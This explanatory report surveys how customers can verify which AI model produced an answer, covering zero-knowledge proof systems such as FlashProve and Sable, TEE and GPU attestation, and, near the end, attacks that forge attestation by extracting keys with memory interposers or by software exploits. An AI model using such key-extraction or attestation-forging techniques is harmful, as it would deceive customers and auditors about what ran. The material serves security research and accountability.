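| zkLLM, the same layer, 2,048 tokens | Generating the witness 44%, opening commitments 26% |
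| DeepProve, Gemma 3 270M | Sumcheck mixed with lookups 45–63%, making commitments 18–25% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, part of one block | Making commitments 56% |

Speeding up one step may therefore save little time overall. Xia and colleagues made four software changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, but its proving time for one layer only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed it down.

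The time needed to open a model's weights hardly changes with the length of the text, because the weights stay the same. In tests of VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. A provider can spread the fixed time for the weights over several requests by proving them together. Sable took only 2.74 times as long to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens as to prove one.

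Data movement took at most 8% of the time where Xia and colleagues could measure it. Memory mattered more, because a proof couldn't run without enough of it. DeepProve used 60 GB of the host computer's memory for a 64-token input and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, with a model of only 270 million parameters. It failed on a 40 GB GPU, and none of the configurations they tried could produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg used a much faster system, but it also ran out of memory on his 96 GB GPU with a text of about 32,000 tokens.

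### Published speeds from 2024 to 2026

ZKML, one of the early systems for language models, appeared in 2024 and translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. Sun and colleagues published zkLLM the same year. It took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens per second.

In 2025, Qu and colleagues took 21.8 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2 on a server without a GPU. They do not state the input length, but Xia and colleagues infer from the size of the matrices that it was 32 tokens. DeepProve (2026) proves a whole generated reply. Its developers report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, also on CPUs.

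Reported proving speeds rose sharply in the second half of 2026. On 11 August the company Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and published results for its prover, which noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes. The company labels them alpha results on a single H100, a newer data-centre GPU than the A100. Xia and colleagues list 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, handling one request at a time and producing proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives 53 to 77 tokens per second and adds that Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The prover accepts up to 16,000 tokens and works on a quantised model, and Attestable calls both limits temporary.

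VerInf held the earlier record for a very large model. According to Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, or 51 seconds per token. Anthropic later used the same 400-billion-parameter model for FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second. If Anthropic's account of VerInf is right, FlashProve is roughly 5,700 times as fast.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens in one text | Tokens proved per second |
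|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2 13B | One A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124M | CPU server | About 32 | 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124M | CPU server | Varies | 2.9 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | Varies | 1.4 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | – | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | Up to about 16,000 | 53–77 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 | 1,024 | 110 |
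| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 44 |

The last column is a poor ranking of the systems because models differ in how many parameters they use per token. Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model whose layers contain many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. A token uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters, half as many as a token in Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg therefore divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. The result is 30 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. If every token in Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion parameters, the figure for Attestable is 0.42 to 0.61. By this measure, the three newest systems are about equally fast.

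Some of the progress since zkLLM comes from better chips. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as an A100 and a higher clock speed. Sable's advantage over zkLLM is 40 to 64 times, so better methods and an easier task account for a factor of roughly 11 to 18. The task is easier because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, and Solberg recommends the system only for open models.

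The systems also differ in the number formats they use, the chance of error they accept, and the size of their proofs. zkLLM's proofs are under 200 kB, FlashProve's are about 19 MB, and Sable's are 135 MiB for a text of 4,096 tokens. Part of the difference in size comes from accepting larger proofs to save proving time. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with elliptic-curve commitments and with hash-based ones. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large but took a third less time to produce. The two versions also used different finite fields, which may explain some of the time saved.

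Few outsiders have repeated any of these measurements. Xia and colleagues got 57 tokens per minute from DeepProve in a setting for which its developers report 64. They also timed zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated that all 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, almost twice the time that Sun and colleagues report for a model nearly twice the size. Xia and colleagues used a different version of the code and a slower type of A100, so the gap does not show that the original figure was wrong.

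### What FlashProve proves

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They took a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights and converted it into an exact integer calculation, with lookup tables for the non-linear steps. FlashProve works in a 64-bit field and uses hash-based commitments. Its proofs hide the model's weights.

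Before it can prove anything, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. A customer downloads this 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof of about 18.8 MB for each request. The text itself, at 1,024 tokens, is only about 4 kB. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

The prover takes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time and needs 223 seconds for the batch. This is where the headline speed comes from:

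24 × 1,024 tokens / 223 s = 110 tokens per second

Each request therefore takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time, but its proof isn't ready until the whole batch is finished, nearly four minutes after the start. The provider also needs a computer with 260 to 290 GB of ordinary memory, because the prover loads the weights onto the GPU in pieces about the size of a layer.

Those 110 tokens per second are tokens the model reads. In the main benchmark, each proof checks only one output token, by showing that the committed integer model, given the text in the window, assigns its highest score to the stated next token. So the prover checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

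FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. Anthropic found no measurable difference in speed, since one pass covers the whole reply. But this mode has a looser rule for accepting tokens, which allows some that did not get the highest score, within limits that somebody has to set. Ticong points out that passing this check does not establish how the text was produced. A proof covers only the positions that the provider selected, so a customer must check that these include the text she relies on.

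Anthropic lists several other restrictions. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, counting prompt and reply together. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and only with deterministic decoding, so it does not cover the random choice of tokens that many services use. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes verification. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but those proofs do not cover the fast verifier.

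To keep the weights hidden, FlashProve can also use each commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests. One GPU would need almost five years to prove that many. A service that proved a million requests a day would reach the limit in 16 or 17 days and then spend another 39 minutes on a new commitment, which is negligible.

### Ordinary replies do not match the integer model

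Anthropic compared 192 replies from the usual floating-point version of the model with the integer version. None matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Anthropic compared only scores and did not produce full proofs, but an honest provider serving the floating-point model could not have proved any of these replies under the strict rule.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differs from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout with a probability of

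0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. Real mismatches are not independent, and they may be rarer in a model's own replies than in the encyclopedia text that Anthropic used. Even so, small differences at single tokens are enough to explain 0 out of 192.

In *FlashProve-Next*, a single-author preprint, Song (2026) treats this mismatch as the main weakness of such systems and argues that an honest provider's failures to produce a proof also leak information about the hidden calculation.

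Serving the integer model to everyone avoids the mismatch but can lower accuracy. Solberg wrote software to serve an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with the floating-point original. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 88.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 83.2% and 88.6% for the original. The two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles.

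The loss of speed was greater. With 32 requests at a time, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, the integer software produced 213 tokens per second. SGLang, a widely used serving program, produced 366 with an 8-bit floating-point version of the same model. A provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to handle the same traffic, even if it never proved an answer. Better software could narrow the gap, since Solberg's software handles only two prompts at a time and uses matrix routines from an older generation of chips.

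### Proving one request in a thousand

To measure FlashProve's overhead, Anthropic ran the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s with vLLM, another common serving program. Per GPU, the proofs took about 72 times as long as prompt processing across the runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. If a provider proves a fraction f of its requests and the overhead is k, the extra GPU time is f × k:

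- Proving every request adds 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prompt processing.
- Proving one in 100 adds 70% to 95%.
- Proving one in 1,000 adds 7% to 9.5%.

A provider that runs prompts on 1,000 GPUs would thus need 70 to 95 more to prove one request in 1,000. Most answers would come without a proof, so this rate suits an auditor looking for a widespread swap better than a customer who cares about one particular answer.

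These percentages exclude the cost of serving the integer model. To be able to prove any request that an auditor picks, a provider must serve the integer model to all its customers. With Solberg's software, that would cost several times as much as the proofs.

A provider can also prove only part of each answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers. It covers models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, but the largest result comes from a single run, and most of the other timings are also single observations.

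Song samples blocks of the ordinary floating-point calculation and checks each against its own inputs, with a tolerance for rounding, so the provider can keep its usual software and random decoding. The savings are still mostly theoretical. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. FlashProve needs half that time for 24 requests to a model that uses 27 times as many parameters per token. Song's default settings also let a provider skip just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take about 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

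### Long prompts and reasoning traces

A limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most documents, long conversations and *reasoning traces*, the text that many current models write before they answer. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Most of the other computation grows in proportion to the length.

Solberg's measurements allow a rough estimate of how this plays out. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens together, and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens. Both jobs involve the same number of tokens, but the single long text has four times as many comparisons. Let q be the time for the comparisons in the four short texts and t the time for everything else. Then

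t + q = 253 and t + 4q = 398,

which gives q ≈ 48 and t ≈ 205. Attention accounts for about half the work at 16,384 tokens, in line with Solberg's own description. For a text eight times as long, 131,072 tokens, the estimate is

8 × 205 + 64 × 4 × 48 ≈ 13,900 seconds,

or 3.9 hours for a single request. At the rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses, this would cost nearly $10, compared with 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. The estimate extends two measurements a long way and ignores the memory limit that stopped Sable at 32,000 tokens. Models that restrict most of their layers to nearby tokens would be cheaper to prove.

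Reasoning traces, by contrast, reduce proving time relative to the time it takes to run the model. A server writes a reply much more slowly than it reads a prompt, while the prover can process the finished reply in a single pass. In Solberg's tests, with 32 requests at a time, the 8-bit model read about 9,000 tokens per second and wrote 542, while Sable proved about 65 per second for texts of 4,096 tokens. By these figures, proving tokens takes about 140 times as long as reading them but only 8 times as long as writing them.

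For a service that generates long traces, proving one request in 1,000 would therefore add less to the total GPU bill than the 7% to 9.5% calculated for prompts alone. Larger batches would shrink this advantage because they make generation more efficient. The absolute cost of proving a request still rises with every token in the trace, and it rises faster than proportionally once the text is long.

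Many providers also hide the trace from the customer. FlashProve's verifier checks a proof against the question and the answer, so it would need another mechanism to cover the hidden text between them. Song's design includes one, but it has not been tested on large models.

### Whether anyone uses such proofs

No laboratory is known to attach such proofs to the answers of its commercial models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic has released the code under an open licence but labels it an unmaintained research artefact.

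For a frontier developer, model size may no longer be the main obstacle. FlashProve already handles 400 billion parameters on one GPU, and the computation it needs depends mostly on how many parameters each token uses. The developer would still need to serve an integer model, disclose its architecture, and extend the proofs to random decoding and to texts perhaps a hundred times as long.

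## How does a chip attest to the software and model it runs?

Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. The provider runs the model on ordinary chips with a security mode switched on, and each chip signs a report of the software it loaded. In tests published in 2026, this mode cut a server's output by between about 1% and nearly 40%, and most of the larger losses came from model-serving software that its developers had not yet adapted to it. The customer still has to trust the chip maker. The report alone covers only software, so connecting it to a model and an answer takes further steps.

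According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. On servers, the TEE is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete operating system and its programs, which the processor isolates from the host computer. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

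### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a customer check from anywhere what software a TEE has loaded. The details vary between chips, but in outline it goes like this:

1. The chip maker puts a private signing key into each chip at the factory and certifies the matching public key. In NVIDIA's graphics processors, no software or firmware can read this key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
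2. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the hardware adds that hash to a running record. This is *measured boot*, and the final record is the *measurement*.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce.
5. The customer checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip maker.
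6. She compares the measurement with published reference values and stops if they differ.

The running record works as a chain. If Sₙ is the nth piece of software and ‖ joins two strings, the hardware computes

Rₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Sₙ)).

Software can add to this record but cannot erase an entry without restarting the machine. If an operator replaces the program that loads the model, the software that runs before it records the new program's hash before the new program starts. This changes the final value, and nobody can feasibly find further entries that would restore the old one.

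The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a report from a properly configured machine and sends it again after loading different software.

A related feature, *Secure Boot*, blocks software that lacks an approved signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's chips use it to reject firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. This protects the machine, but a remote customer still needs the signed report to know what the machine is running.

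A measurement is just a long number, so somebody has to publish the measurements of trustworthy software. NVIDIA does this for its own firmware and runs a service that checks the combined evidence from the GPU and the CPU. Customers who rely on this service have to trust it as well. For the provider's own software, outsiders need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the measured program. Without that confirmation, an auditor could approve harmless source code while the TEE runs something else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to confirm the match, the cleanest of which is a *reproducible build*, where everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file.

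### From attested software to one answer

The customer now knows what software the machine loaded, though it may have loaded that software weeks before her request. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

The measurement may not identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that decrypts and runs whatever weights the model's owner supplies. A provider could therefore replace the advertised model with a cheaper one without changing the measurement.

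The loader can supply the missing link as follows:

1. It hashes the weights as it loads them, which gives the value *c*.
2. It creates a signing key inside the TEE and never releases the private half.
3. It asks the hardware for a report that includes a hash of the public key. Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field for such data.
4. After each answer, it signs *c* together with hashes of the input *x*, the procedure *P* and the output *y*.

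The customer checks the report once and the signature on every answer. She also compares *c* with the value the developer published, and *x* and *y* with what she sent and received. If she puts a random value in her request, she knows the signature is new.

Each part is necessary. If the report left out the key, the operator could show a genuine report from one machine and send answers from another. If the signature left out *c*, a machine that held several models could answer with any of them. If the signature left out *x*, a relay could pass off the signed answer to a different question as the answer to this one.

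Unlike a provider's ordinary signing key, this key exists only inside the TEE, and the only program that can use it has code that outsiders can inspect. The same kind of key could also sign a log of an agent's actions or a benchmark score.

The chip never checks the weights, so an error in the loader can make *c* wrong. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, mentions an attack the company built that uses such code to swap a model's weights during loading. A loader that hashed the file and then ran its code could attest to weights that are no longer in memory. The loader should therefore accept only formats limited to plain numbers.

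Existing designs mostly use the TEE's key to encrypt messages instead of signing answers. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that combines attestation of the TEE with a new secret key that a laptop and the TEE agree on for each session. Only the two of them have the key, so the laptop's owner knows that the reply came from the attested software. But the session gives an auditor no evidence of this, because she could have used the key to write the reply herself. A signed answer does give an auditor evidence, and the customer can check it even if it arrives through a relay.

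Attestation also avoids several limits of current proof systems. It works with the usual floating-point model, random token sampling and any length of text the server can handle. Signing itself takes well under a millisecond.

### Joining a confidential virtual machine to a GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, which are separate chips from the CPU, so the protection has to extend across the connection between the two. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how this works on two generations of NVIDIA chips, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

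The GPU starts in confidential mode, which blocks outside access to the user's data and disables debugging ports and performance counters. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a shared secret key. Next, the virtual machine attests the GPU, and programs can use the GPU only if this check succeeds. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU clears its state and destroys the keys.

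The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver puts encrypted data into a shared area called a *bounce buffer*, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that fails to match if anyone has changed the contents. Both sides also count the messages, so a resent message also fails the check.

The two generations protect different parts of the system:

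| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Between the CPU and the GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or directly with compatible CPUs |
| Between GPUs, over NVIDIA's NVLink connection | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Outside access blocked, encryption unclear | Outside access blocked, encryption unclear |

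Sources differ on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted (the last row). Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that it stays encrypted there. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys for GPU memory, but they describe the GPU decrypting data as it moves into protected memory. That suggests the hardware blocks others from accessing this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents.

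NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted, but other software on the host cannot reach it because all eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine. NVIDIA says that leaving out the encryption improves performance, and that attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them.

Someone with physical access to the circuit board is a greater concern, because they might be able to change the activations passing between GPUs. The answer would then be wrong even though every attestation report was genuine. NVIDIA designed confidential mode to withstand basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones, and researchers have broken several TEEs with physical attacks. A provider that owns its data centre has unlimited access to its machines, so attestation gives stronger evidence when the party making the claim does not control the hardware, as when a model developer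 rents machines from a cloud company.

### How much speed the protection costs

Early tests found that confidential mode caused small losses in speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models on a single GPU with the mode on and off. When an H100 handled one request at a time, confidential mode slowed token generation by 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and did not slow it for Llama 3.1 70B. On the newer H200, the slowdowns were 8.8% and 2.3%. Zhu and colleagues estimated the loss at below 7% for most typical queries, but the wait for the first token grew by 18% to 26% with the two smaller models.

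In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on H100s. They also ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs without a GPU. The TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% on one processor but by 12% to 24% on two, partly because the processors have to encrypt the data they exchange.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a rented Google Cloud machine. With Mistral-7B at ten requests per second, total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15.0%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B at five requests per second, it fell from 994 to 820, or 17.5%. Wang and colleagues report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower number. The first token took 21.8% longer with Mistral and 27.8% longer with Qwen. At full load with Qwen,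 the confidential machine levelled off at 0.84 requests per second and the unprotected one at 1.01. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity, but they did not measure what caused the slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid offer a likely explanation, based on tests of the newer B200. To generate a token, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of small jobs. Submitting one job took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the commands travel over an encrypted channel. With one model, the serving program vLLM submitted about 185 jobs for each step of generation, which adds

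185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 ms, but the calculations inside the GPU took hardly any longer. Software can bundle the jobs so that one submission starts many of them. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

SGLang, another serving program, normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy. This mode reduced the standard version's throughput by 34% to 39% with Qwen3-8B, and a patched version's by about 1% or less in most tests with Qwen2.5-72B. Fixed delays slow a larger model proportionally less, so these results do not isolate the effect of the patch. In another comparison, the patch reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without confidential mode.

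When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they send each other. Asad and Grunseid tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Their main test ran 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token reply. Output fell by 1.5% on four B200 GPUs, and by 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions on eight B200s.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Loss of output |
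|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One H100 | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | One H100 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | One B200 | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
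| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

The loss on several GPUs depends on the share of time they spend exchanging data. With replies of 256 tokens, it rose to 14.4% on eight B200s, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and replies of 2,048, it was too small to distinguish from noise. Encryption slowed direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%. For a common operation that combines results from all the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid list a 10% loss, but the speeds in the same table, 156 and 185 GB per second, imply 16%. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in two set-ups and 24% longer in a third, which used an 8-bit number format.

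NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, although its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid write for the company Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful. Still, each test compared a single set-up with the mode on and off, and the two sets of results for large models are close.

Confidential mode slows a provider much more if it keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 load three models in turn as requests arrived. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off. Most of the difference came from encrypting the weights on their way to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a B200 at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. At the encrypted speeds, filling the chip's 183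 GB of usable memory would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of about four. This delay would hardly affect a service that loads a model once and keeps it in memory.

Even the largest of these losses is tiny compared with the overhead of FlashProve's proofs. With attestation, it would be practical for a provider to sign every answer instead of proving one in a thousand.

### Attestation at frontier scale

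Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory. At one byte per parameter, that could hold a model of nearly 1.5 trillion parameters, though the server needs some of the memory for activations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. So one confidential server could hold many of these models, but the largest would need lower precision or several servers.

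Confidential mode is harder to use across several servers. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs and their encrypted buffers. Large services often process prompts on one group of machines and generate replies on another, which requires moving a lot of data between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this transfer to be difficult in confidential mode but did not measure it.

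NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system is meant to protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit. A rack of this size would remove much of the need to spread a model over separate servers. *Confidential AI Solutions*, an NVIDIA product page, says the system will run nearly as fast as it would without encryption, but gives no test results.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) notes that not all AI accelerators fully support confidential computing. For those that don't, Anthropic was exploring a design in which a small trusted program decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Anthropic would then rely on its cloud providers to protect the data centre and the software that separates virtual machines.

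### Which services let an outsider check the model

Companies have built confidential AI services mainly to keep users' data private. A service can do this well without disclosing which model produced an answer.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. In its 2024 announcement, reproduced on the German website ComputerBase, Apple promises that devices will send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, and that it will publish the software image of every production version. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can inspect these releases, start one in a virtual machine on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Apple also released the source code of some components.

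Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key would not be enough to forge it.

Outsiders can therefore check Apple's software. They can also check the model if the published measurements cover a software image that contains the weights or fixes their hash, but not if the measurements cover only code. Trail of Bits reported that, at the launch in 2024, the cryptographer Matthew Green found it unclear which machine-learning code and binaries Apple would open to audit.

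Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for users' devices. Its central promise is that only the user, and not Google, can read the user's data. Google could keep this privacy promise while changing the model behind the service.

Google also has a tool for companies that run their own models on its cloud. According to Google Cloud, an application sends its prompts over an encrypted connection to a server that has attested to running an authorised program. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the model developer Cohere describes the company's comparable service, in which Intel's attestation service checks the evidence before the customer sends any data. In both cases, the customer learns which model is running only if the attested software identifies the weights.

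Anthropic's design with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, is early research, not a product. A server that holds the decryption keys checks the attestation and releases the keys only to an approved loader. This assures Anthropic that its weights stay inside trusted machines. Customers can't check anything under this design, but Anthropic was also exploring a version in which outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

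A customer who wanted to verify an answer from this system would face two more problems. First, the loader accepts programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them, so she would have to trust that review or see the programs herself. Second, a separate server decrypts her request and turns it into tokens before the loader receives it. If the loader signed its input, the signature would cover only those tokens, and she would need attestation of the separate server to confirm that they match what she wrote.

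*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open design for running language models on widely available trusted execution environments (TEEs), because a provider that controls both the hardware and the software can otherwise read everything its users send.

Apple, Google and Anthropic are not known to sign individual answers together with a hash of the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to prototyping signed outputs, which could fill this gap if the signing key stays inside a TEE. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Customers could keep their prompts private from launch, but to check the model they would also need a published hash of its weights and a TEE that signs that hash with each answer.

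## When can a proof or attestation pass and still be false?

An attestation report can carry a genuine signature and still be false if someone has extracted the signing key from a chip. In 2025, researchers did this to current Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The provider of an AI service often owns or controls the server, so it has a good opportunity to do the same. Mathematical proofs have no such key to steal, but mistakes in the software that defines or checks them can allow a false statement to pass.

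### Attacks on the memory of a server

A processor keeps most of a TEE's data in separate memory modules and encrypts it on the way there. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory, to watch or redirect this traffic.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the device for the WireTap attack from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. They attacked SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they obtained the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

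Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs less than 50 euros. The device redirects memory requests, so an attacker can alter protected data as well as read it. An operator could therefore change a program after the chip had measured it, and a genuine attestation report would describe software that was no longer running. The attack affects SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, it leaves no trace.

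In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection switched on.

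Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A loader that signs each of an AI service's answers would also keep its key in such a machine. An operator who extracted that key could sign an answer from any model, and the chip's report would still be genuine.

They also tried the attack on AI software, running a language-model front end without any TEE protection and passing NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer. This worked without breaking the GPU because nothing reliably tied its report to the machine that was answering.

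Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A thief with a few minutes in a server room would struggle to get that control, but the operator already has it because they installed the operating system.

### Attacks that need only software

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) attacked AMD's SEV-SNP without touching the hardware. While the machine was starting, they made AMD's security processor report that SEV-SNP was active even though the table that protects the memory was not set up properly. They could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

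The attacker needs control of the host software and the motherboard's firmware. A cloud operator has this control, and AMD's design explicitly does not trust either component. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that makes the same security processor write to memory for the attacker.

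Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went after the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. They worked on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. These chips are supposed to give each firmware version its own key. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives

Kᵥ = the secret seed, hashed 255 − v times.

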